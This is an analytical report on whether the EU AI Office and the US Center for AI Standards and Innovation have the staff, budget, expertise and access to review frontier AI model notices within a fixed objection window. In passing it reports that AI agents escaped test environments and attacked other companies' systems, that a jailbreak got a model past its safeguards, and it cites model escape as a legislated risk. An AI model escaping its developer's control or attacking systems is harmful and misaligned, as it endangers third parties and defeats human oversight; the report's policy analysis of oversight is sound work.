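# Whether AI regulators could review frontier model notices within a fixed window

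## What an objection window would ask of an AI regulator

An objection window is a fixed period in which a company must hold back a product while a regulator decides whether to oppose it. Governments use objection windows for mergers, new chemicals and drug trials. Several proposals would extend them to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The developer would send a regulator a notice describing the model, its tests and its safeguards, then wait, usually for 30 to 90 days, before releasing the model.

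An objection window lets officials examine a model before its public release and gives the developer a date to plan around, provided the officials finish in time. In Europe, the notices would most likely go to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. In the United States, a likely recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Agencies in California, New York and Illinois might also receive notices under state law. None of these bodies has run an objection window for AI models, so any judgement of whether they could has to start from the work a review would involve.

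### From notice to decision

Details differ from field to field, but a notify-and-wait procedure usually runs like this:

1. The developer and the regulator talk before any formal filing, and the developer may send drafts. This stage, pre-notification, does not count towards the window.
2. The developer files the notice.
3. Staff check that the file holds everything the rules require. If a document is missing they send the file back, and the clock does not start.
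4. Once staff accept the file, the clock starts and reviewers examine the case. Many regimes allow a clock stop, a pause in the window, usually while the regulator waits for more information.
5. Before the window closes the regulator objects, allows release on conditions (stronger safeguards, say, or a smaller circle of customers), or stays silent.

An objection window needs a legal default rule to determine whether the product may go ahead or must keep waiting if the window ends without a decision.

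An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a developer files a complete notice on 1 March under a 60-day window, which ends on 30 April. The regulator's two biology specialists are busy with another company's model and cannot finish their review until 15 May, 75 days after the filing. The developer expects the new model to earn $2 million a day.

If the default is that the product may go ahead, the developer releases the model on 30 April and loses nothing. For 15 days, customers use a model whose biological risks the regulator has not finished judging. If the specialists then find that users can easily get past the model's safeguards with prompts, the regulator has to withdraw a product already in use. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone can copy to run it, the regulator can no longer withdraw it. If the default is that the product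 must keep waiting, the agency is just as late, but the public runs none of this risk and the developer loses about $30 million in sales through no fault of its own.

The default also affects how officials behave before the deadline. If the product can go ahead once the deadline passes, officials who are running late have a reason to object on thin grounds just to hold it. If the product must keep waiting, delay has little consequence for them, and a backlog can build up.

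A clock stop can hide a late decision. If the regulator asks for test logs on day 40 and the developer takes 20 days to send them, the window now ends on 20 May. The specialists finish on 15 May as before, and the agency can truthfully report that it decided on day 55 of 60, although the developer has waited 75 days. Long pre-notification talks have a similar effect, so met deadlines are weak evidence of speed unless someone has also counted the days outside the window.

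Legislators already have to choose what happens when a review runs late. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, but could go ahead if the government did not complete the review in time. An understaffed NSA would therefore delay a developer by 60 days at most, and the public would bear the risk of anything left unreviewed. Congress chose the opposite default for new chemicals in 2016, when it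 replaced permission to proceed after the deadline with a duty to keep waiting.

### Three depths of review

"Review" can mean checking that the file is complete, judging the developer's safety argument on paper, or testing the model independently. These tasks require such different resources that an agency that can do one well may be unable to begin another.

| Depth of review | Staff | Model access | Computing |
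|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Case officers or lawyers with a checklist | None | Office computers |
| Paper review | Specialists in model evaluation, cyber security, biology and chemistry | Not essential, but reviewers need detailed test results and the right to ask for more | Modest, enough to re-analyse the developer's data |
| Independent testing | The same specialists, plus engineers who build and run tests | The version meant for release, preferably also one with its safeguards off, and full logs | Substantial, on secure systems |

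A completeness check catches a missing report on biological risk but not a bad one. That may be enough for a regulator that only wants a record of who released what, and a few staff could probably do the check within any of the proposed windows.

Paper review starts from the safety argument, the developer's chain of claims and evidence that the model will not cause serious harm. A simple argument might be that the model did poorly when testers asked it to help a novice make a weapon, that filters blocked the few useful answers it gave, and that release is therefore acceptably safe. A reviewer has to ask whether the developer tested the version it means to release or an earlier one, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and whether the filters faced skilled attackers or only a standard list of bad questions. People who have run such tests are best placed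 to ask, but even they depend on the developer's measurements, because a careless test can look much like a careful one in a written summary.

Independent testing removes much of that dependence, but it is becoming more laborious as developers turn models into agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions without a person prompting each one. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, which testers can find only by going through all its steps. A regulator that tests agents therefore needs the logs and enough time and staff to read them.

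Proposals in Congress differ in how much of this work they would give to officials. A 2024 bill, summarised by Senator Hassan's office, would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department to ensure that the most advanced models were evaluated before deployment, much as the government screens foreign investments. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA both the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, which implies that the agency would both review documents and test the model. Under the Frontier Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers, which would move much of the work out of government. In MeriTalk's account, Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security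 clearances to replace government reviews.

### The nearest thing in force: Executive Order 14409

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a frontier developer to notify a regulator and then wait before releasing a model. States including New York and California have legislated on frontier models, as Pillsbury notes, but their laws apparently require no such wait. Federal rules were still proposals when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed them on 18 November in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm expected divided government to leave the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

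President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government's access therefore comes before the first selected companies receive the model, which may be well before a public launch. The developer and the government can also choose those companies together. News reports often place the 30 days before public release instead, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) did.

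The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models are covered based on a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered. Other drafts are broader. Bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026), which would create an AI risk board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health. Reviewers using that definition would have to consider how someone might later modify a model, as well as what it can already do.

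More basically, the order lacks an objection window because it doesn't require the developer to wait or give officials the power to object. The 30 days are only a limit on the government's access. Section 3 expressly withholds authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A default rule would have no effect here, since a developer may release its model whether or not the testers have finished.

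Developers may still plan around the period. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says the administration seems to want something close to pre-deployment approval through voluntary participation. Representative Gottheimer thought that too weak, and said in a statement from his office (2026) that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried instead about giving the government too much power. He told The Register that a government role in choosing early partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government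 access to frontier models*.

The 30-day figure came out of a negotiation. Mondaq describes it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Prairie Public and Tom's Hardware report that the version Trump declined to sign in May had 90 days, while Mondaq says only that earlier drafts "reportedly" did. An early unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory. The laboratories reportedly wanted 14 days, but this is unconfirmed. None of these accounts connects 14, 30 or 90 days to an estimate of how long the testing would take, so the number in the order is poor evidence that 30 days is enough.

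The framework might settle some of this, but the White House has kept it private. It was ready by its 1 August deadline, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials announced this on 3 August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many people would do the testing, or what the testers would have to give a developer on day 30.

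A newer proposal would impose a delay of similar length on training rather than release. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). His outline separately included independent safety testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

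### What counts as capacity

An agency's capacity to run an objection window depends on four things that an outsider can check: staff, money, expertise, and the authority to obtain access and act on findings. A surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, an agency with a large budget but no access can test only what the public already has, and one with broad powers but no biologists has no sound basis for objecting on biological grounds.

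The staff available for reviews are those in post who can work on notices, usually fewer than the total headcount. The budget has to cover salaries, computing, contractors and secure premises. Order 14409 provides no money for this, since agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". Expertise is harder to measure, though job descriptions, security clearances and published evaluations give some indication. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which removes part of that evidence for CAISI.

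Legal texts show what authority a regulator has, but its access and action need to be checked separately. CAISI's access depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI has since called for mandatory testing by CAISI. Private evaluators are in a weaker position than CAISI because the big developers can limit what they see or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out.

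Proposals differ widely in how much power they would give the government to stop AI development. Under the Frontier Act, according to WLRN's summary, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. Only the Commerce Department could move against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under this bill, a reviewer who found something worrying but less clear-cut on day 55 would have no grounds to block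 the model.

The government can also stop a model without an objection window. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five senators recount the episode in a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office published with *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Officials later described the cause as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The department restored full access after 18 days of private negotiation. The episode shows that the department had the authority to act quickly, but reveals much less about whether it had the people and expertise to examine a model thoroughly before release.

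## Staff, budget and expertise at the EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had most of the authority that an objection window would need. Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the European market. It can evaluate a model only if the documents don't resolve its questions or its expert panel warns of a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm), so it normally reviews documents before testing. The office cannot make a developer wait for its review, so it has never had to finish one by a fixed date.

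### How many people could review a model

Published counts of the office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the highest count in a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The lowest, from Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, covers only the unit that evaluates advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts both that unit and the one for regulation and compliance. An AFP report in The New Indian Express gives another total for the whole office. Two older counts come from *Getting serious about AI rules* by Axel Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, and from Transformer's *Hiring struggles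 are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office, with about 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office | Transformer |
| Mid-2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Mid-2026, before August | Over 40 | AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
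| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates advanced models | Stan |
| End of July 2026 | 71 | Regulation and Compliance unit plus AI Safety unit | Politis |
| October 2026 | Around 125 | Whole office | The New Indian Express |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Contract posts expected in the same two units, not yet people | Politis |

The October 2026 total is 15 lower than the summer one, probably because it is out of date rather than because the office lost staff. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* gives "more than 125 staff", the same figure Transformer reported a year earlier. The page mentions a political agreement of May 2026, so someone has edited it since then, apparently without updating the staff count. AFP may well have taken its number from there.

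The figures of 36 and "over 40" presumably both describe the AI Safety unit, since no other unit on the Commission's list of six fits. Recent arrivals, or counting trainees and seconded staff differently, could explain the small gap. Depending on which figure is right, the compliance unit has between 30 and 35 people. The other four units deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good", and would have little to do with a frontier model notice.

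That leaves about 70 people who might work on notices, of whom perhaps 40 could do the technical part. Even 40 is a generous estimate, because Virkkunen said that a majority of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, and a majority of 40 could be as few as 21. The published figures don't show how many of them can judge a test of biological capabilities, how many have evaluated a frontier model before, or how much time they have left after meetings and legal drafting. Hiring ten more lawyers would increase the office's headcount without speeding up its review of a virology evaluation.

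### Other work for the same staff

The office's other duties grew just as its enforcement powers began. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it must enforce the Act's rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes, as well as its bans. A further ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December.

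The office also handles complaints. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes separate channels, including one for companies that build products on someone else's model. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint from such a company can lead to an inquiry. Part of the office's workload therefore depends on how many complaints it receives. In cases about the AI systems it supervises, the office can also inspect premises and interview staff, and those inspections would presumably draw on the compliance unit.

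In November 2025 the Commission planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies try out AI products, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The posts were for these added duties, so they may have done little for frontier model reviews even if the office has filled them all.

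The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028. This reduces the office's workload only modestly, because national authorities enforce most of those rules. Those authorities have been slow to prepare. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. Companies without a national contact might take their questions to the Commission instead.

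### Money, contractors and test facilities

Transformer reports a Center for Future Generations figure of €46.5 million for the office's budget and compares it with the £100 million that UK AISI started with. It does not say what period the €46.5 million covers, or how much goes to salaries, computing and outside contracts. The UK seems to have made the larger initial commitment, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how many models the office could afford to test in a year.

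A small office can pay contractors to run evaluations that it lacks the staff to run itself. The AI Office has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate lot for testing the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. Contractors can build and run the tests, but officials still have to decide what to test, check the results and decide how to act on them. If the office has already signed a contract when a notice arrives, the contractor can start work that week, but a public tender that began on day 1 of a 60-day window would almost certainly finish too late.

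The testers also need somewhere secure to work. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German site Heise, in September the Commission was still setting up its own secure environments for examining the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about it. The office already had the power to demand access to models by then.

### Why posts are slow to fill

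Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's frontier model specialists. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, even if there is money for more posts. Many of these specialists work in the United States, or in cities such as London and Paris, and would have to move to Brussels. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among the staff, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is an unspoken political wish rather than a rule. UK AISI, by comparison, can consider applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

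Pay is another obstacle to hiring at the AI Office. Recent vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, which is comparable to a decent academic salary. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so managers have little room to raise an offer for the right candidate. By contrast, the UK government has let UK AISI pay more than normal civil service rates.

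Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The search for a lead scientific adviser took much longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, around the start of August 2026, some 19 months after the deadline. Senior posts are harder to fill than most, but this one was central to the office's work on testing models.

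The posts expected in 2027 are contract positions, which in the EU institutions generally last for a limited term. This may make the office even harder to staff. Someone leaving an AI company would take a large pay cut for a job that might end after a few years, and the office would have to keep replacing people just as they had learned how to review a model.

The office has still hired good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit's early staff included researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. But at least two staff left for UK AISI in 2025, so the office also has to compete with another government for staff.

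### What the Scientific Panel can add

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, chosen by the Commission, who advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. It first met shortly before enforcement began. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the two grounds for evaluating a model. The office can also appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

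The sixty experts would add less capacity to the safety unit of about 40 than their number suggests, because they are advisers with other work to do. If each could spare two days a month, together they would supply 120 days a month, about as much as six full-time staff, spread over every subject the Act covers. If a notice raised a difficult question about pathogens, perhaps four or five of them could answer it, and some of those might be teaching that month or have ties to the developer that would exclude them.

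The panel is most useful where the office needs a few days of rare expertise, for example to decide whether a developer's test of weapons knowledge was hard enough to be informative. It is a poor substitute for staff on tasks that take weeks of continuous work, such as building a test or reading an agent's logs. Officials also have to brief the experts, arrange secure access for them and turn their advice into a decision that would hold up in court. An alert from the panel would add to the office's workload, since someone has to investigate it.

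### What developers already send

The office already receives some of what a notice would contain. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to notify it "without delay" when a model will count as having systemic risk, EUbusiness reports. The duty applies once the developer knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first notification can therefore arrive well before release, when there may be no finished model to examine.

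Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* lists further documents required for all general-purpose models: technical documentation, a public summary of the training data and a copyright policy. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the office. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments that helps them show compliance. The office can demand the model reports in which signatories describe their risk work. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

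The office spent its first year discussing this material with developers in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it intends to continue them. Staff who have talked with a company for a year know its methods and could probably read its next file faster. These talks resemble pre-notification, so they are weak evidence of how long a formal review would take. The documents also come without the two features that make a notice useful to a reviewer: a complete file on a known date and a developer that has to wait.

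### The first information requests

The office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests that week. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

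The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Euractiv reported that these requests concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The number therefore overstates the safety work involved. A separate set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they protect a model from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission has not said how many companies received this second set, and Virkkunen told Euractiv that some had been left out because the office was already in close contact with them. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic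 wegen KI-Angriffen*, published by cash.ch in October, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

Each request must set a deadline for the reply, but the Commission does not appear to have made these deadlines public. If a company fails to answer, the office can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for not replying only after that. In an objection window, each round of request and reply would either use up review days or pause the window.

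ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November, 77 days after the first requests on 24 August, that the companies had replied and the office was analysing the answers. A 60-day window that opened with the requests would have closed in October, but the companies needed some of the 77 days to write their replies, and the office had no deadline of its own. No finding based on the replies appears to have become public by early December, 100 days after the first requests.

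On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. More staff in Brussels would not solve that problem, because reviewers can't assess incidents that the developer has missed.

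### Five months to test Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. By May the European Commission had met with the company four or five times and still could not say whether it would get access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI had already tested Mythos by then. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own new cyber model without being asked.

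Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic in person for access to Mythos, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The US export order of 12 June then shut out even cyber defenders in partner countries, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. After the order, the EU had to negotiate with the White House, The Next Web (2026) reported. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, but the next day the Commission said Anthropic's offer had still not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

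The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 around 10 September, five months after the announcement. The export order accounts for 18 days of that delay, and another ten weeks passed after it ended. For most of the five months, the EU had no legal power to demand access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the Commission said in the spring that it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Access came more than five weeks after the powers began, and the Commission has not said whether it used them or reached an agreement.

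Staff numbers therefore explain little of the delay, because a safety unit of 160 people would also have spent the summer waiting for the model. The case is better evidence about access, and it suggests that a review window should open only when the regulator has access to the model. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the problem could arise again.

ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, but even this would have been too late for an objection window. Both cases also concern ENISA rather than the AI Office, and neither shows how long testing takes. It is also unclear which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received, or with which safeguards.

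### Would 160 people be enough?

The best-known estimate of the office's needs is from the think tank Pour Demain. According to Christoph, it recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models and judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter.

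Neither account explains how Pour Demain arrived at 160. A sound estimate would need the number of models expected each year, the staff days per model, the time spent on investigations and complaints, and an assumption about how much work contractors do. If two of those inputs were each wrong by half, 160 could become 80 or 300. The number also covers continuing supervision, so it is not an estimate of the staff needed only for reviews before release.

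The request for 160 staff is moderate compared with other figures, though these show only what other bodies have or want. Voss wanted over 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025, citing the 200 that the Commission had promised for enforcing its law on online platforms. In July 2026 the two units had barely a third of that number. UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and had no law to enforce.

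Whether the office could reach 160 people depends on the starting count. AI Founders starts from 36, so the office would have to add 31 people a year for four years, after replacing everyone who leaves. The whole office grew by roughly 37 people a year between December 2024 and mid-2026, so at that rate one unit would have to take most of the growth. Starting from the 71 people in both units, the office would need to add 22 a year. The 40 contract posts would cover nearly half of that gap if the Commission filled them all in 2027, but its record so far makes that doubtful.

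Critics in Parliament think the shortage is already serious. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks. The Commission says the office has "the structures and competencies needed for using enforcement powers". That may well be true if the office runs only a few investigations at a time and chooses when to begin them. With an objection window, developers would choose when to file, and three might do so in the same month.

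## Staff, budget and expertise at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards, and has had three leaders since April 2026. Its agreements with developers already give it the early access to models that the European Commission spent much of 2026 trying to get. Its main weakness is its lack of authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal officials nor developers have any legal duty to act on its findings.

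### The budget

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million in 2026. In the statement explaining the 2026 law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but only "up to" $10 million on CAISI. Some of CAISI's money also has to pay for work unrelated to notices. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that Congress told NIST to evaluate foreign models and compare American and Chinese AI.

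CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts the loan as spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The loan is for building evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, and developing good practice, so most of the testing in an objection window would fit its terms. On IFP's schedule, the loan money ended with fiscal 2026, so unless CAISI had some left over, it began fiscal 2027 with about a third less than it had the year before.

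NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million over its existing $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. AI was the only research area at NIST for which the White House sought an increase. The White House wanted to cut quantum science and biotechnology by about a third each.

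Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill provides $725 million for NIST's research programmes, $4 million less than the president requested. The increase for CAISI could fit within that total if Congress made slightly deeper cuts elsewhere. The Senate Appropriations Committee's equivalent bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), is a committee draft dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) had predicted that Congress would need stopgap laws into the autumn and perhaps beyond. These laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and stop them from starting new programmes.

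Money can be slow to arrive even after Congress agrees on a figure. Negotiators settled the 2026 budget in January, but the executive branch was apparently still reviewing NIST's spending plan in mid-June, according to the presentation *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Less than four months of the fiscal year remained. A manager who learns the budget in summer can hardly hire a biologist or sign a testing contract in time for a notice that arrives in spring.

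### How many people work there

NIST's budget for fiscal 2026 includes 93 AI posts across the whole institute, equivalent to 82 full-time staff. CAISI receives about a fifth of NIST's AI budget, so most of those staff probably work elsewhere in NIST.

CAISI's headcount can only be estimated from indirect evidence. Transformer wrote in mid-2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many people. UK AISI had about 250 staff a year earlier, which would give CAISI about 80 at most. The budget suggests fewer. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee, including benefits and overheads, at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 29, with nothing left for computing or contractors. CAISI may have more people than it pays for if other agencies lend it staff. It probably has between 30 and 80 people.

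The 2027 request would add 34 posts. NIST counts them as 25 full-time staff in the first year because it expects them to be empty for a quarter of the time while it recruits. Fourteen of the posts are for research and evaluation scientists or engineers, and two are for specialists in offensive hacking. No job title refers to biology or chemistry, though the request lists chemical and biological threats among the things CAISI would test for. The two posts for physical scientists might help with chemistry, but CAISI would probably have to rely on existing staff or borrowed experts for biology.

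NIST also forecast that, with the increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, CAISI would publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. These targets don't limit how many models CAISI could review, because it can test a model without publishing anything. Still, they are low compared with the number of releases. Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least five advanced models between April and September 2026: Mythos, Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

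### Expertise and pay

CAISI is widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. His praise deserves some caution because OpenAI has an interest in who tests its models and may prefer CAISI to the security agencies. CAISI has lost staff in 2026, though it is unclear how many or in which subjects.

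Most of the scientific and technical posts in the 2027 request pay either $143,913 or $169,279. That is well above what the AI Office offers, but a small fraction of what the leading AI companies can pay. According to IFP, the ordinary federal scale stops at about $195,000 in Washington, so CAISI would have to use special pay categories to offer senior researchers more.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that he wanted CAISI to recruit testing experts for "tours of duty", limited periods of government service. This might attract people who would never accept a permanent government job. But turnover could be as much of a problem as it is with the AI Office's contract posts, and a specialist who came from Anthropic might have to stay out of Anthropic's cases. If CAISI had only two people who could judge a biology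 test, a conflict like this would leave only one to do the review.

Congress may also limit how many experts CAISI can hire. H.R. 9363, a bill to establish CAISI in law, would cap the number of "critical technical experts", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number.

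### Three leaders since April

In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought his removal stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. Chris Fall then led CAISI for a few months before resigning. By November CAISI still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

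Testers can carry on without a permanent director, but in the last days of an objection window someone senior has to decide whether to object, and may have to defend that decision against a company losing millions of dollars a day. An acting director has less standing to do this, and CAISI's acting director also has to run an institute with about 2,700 posts. If the job changed hands on day 50 of a 60-day window, the new director would have ten days to understand weeks of testing and reach a decision.

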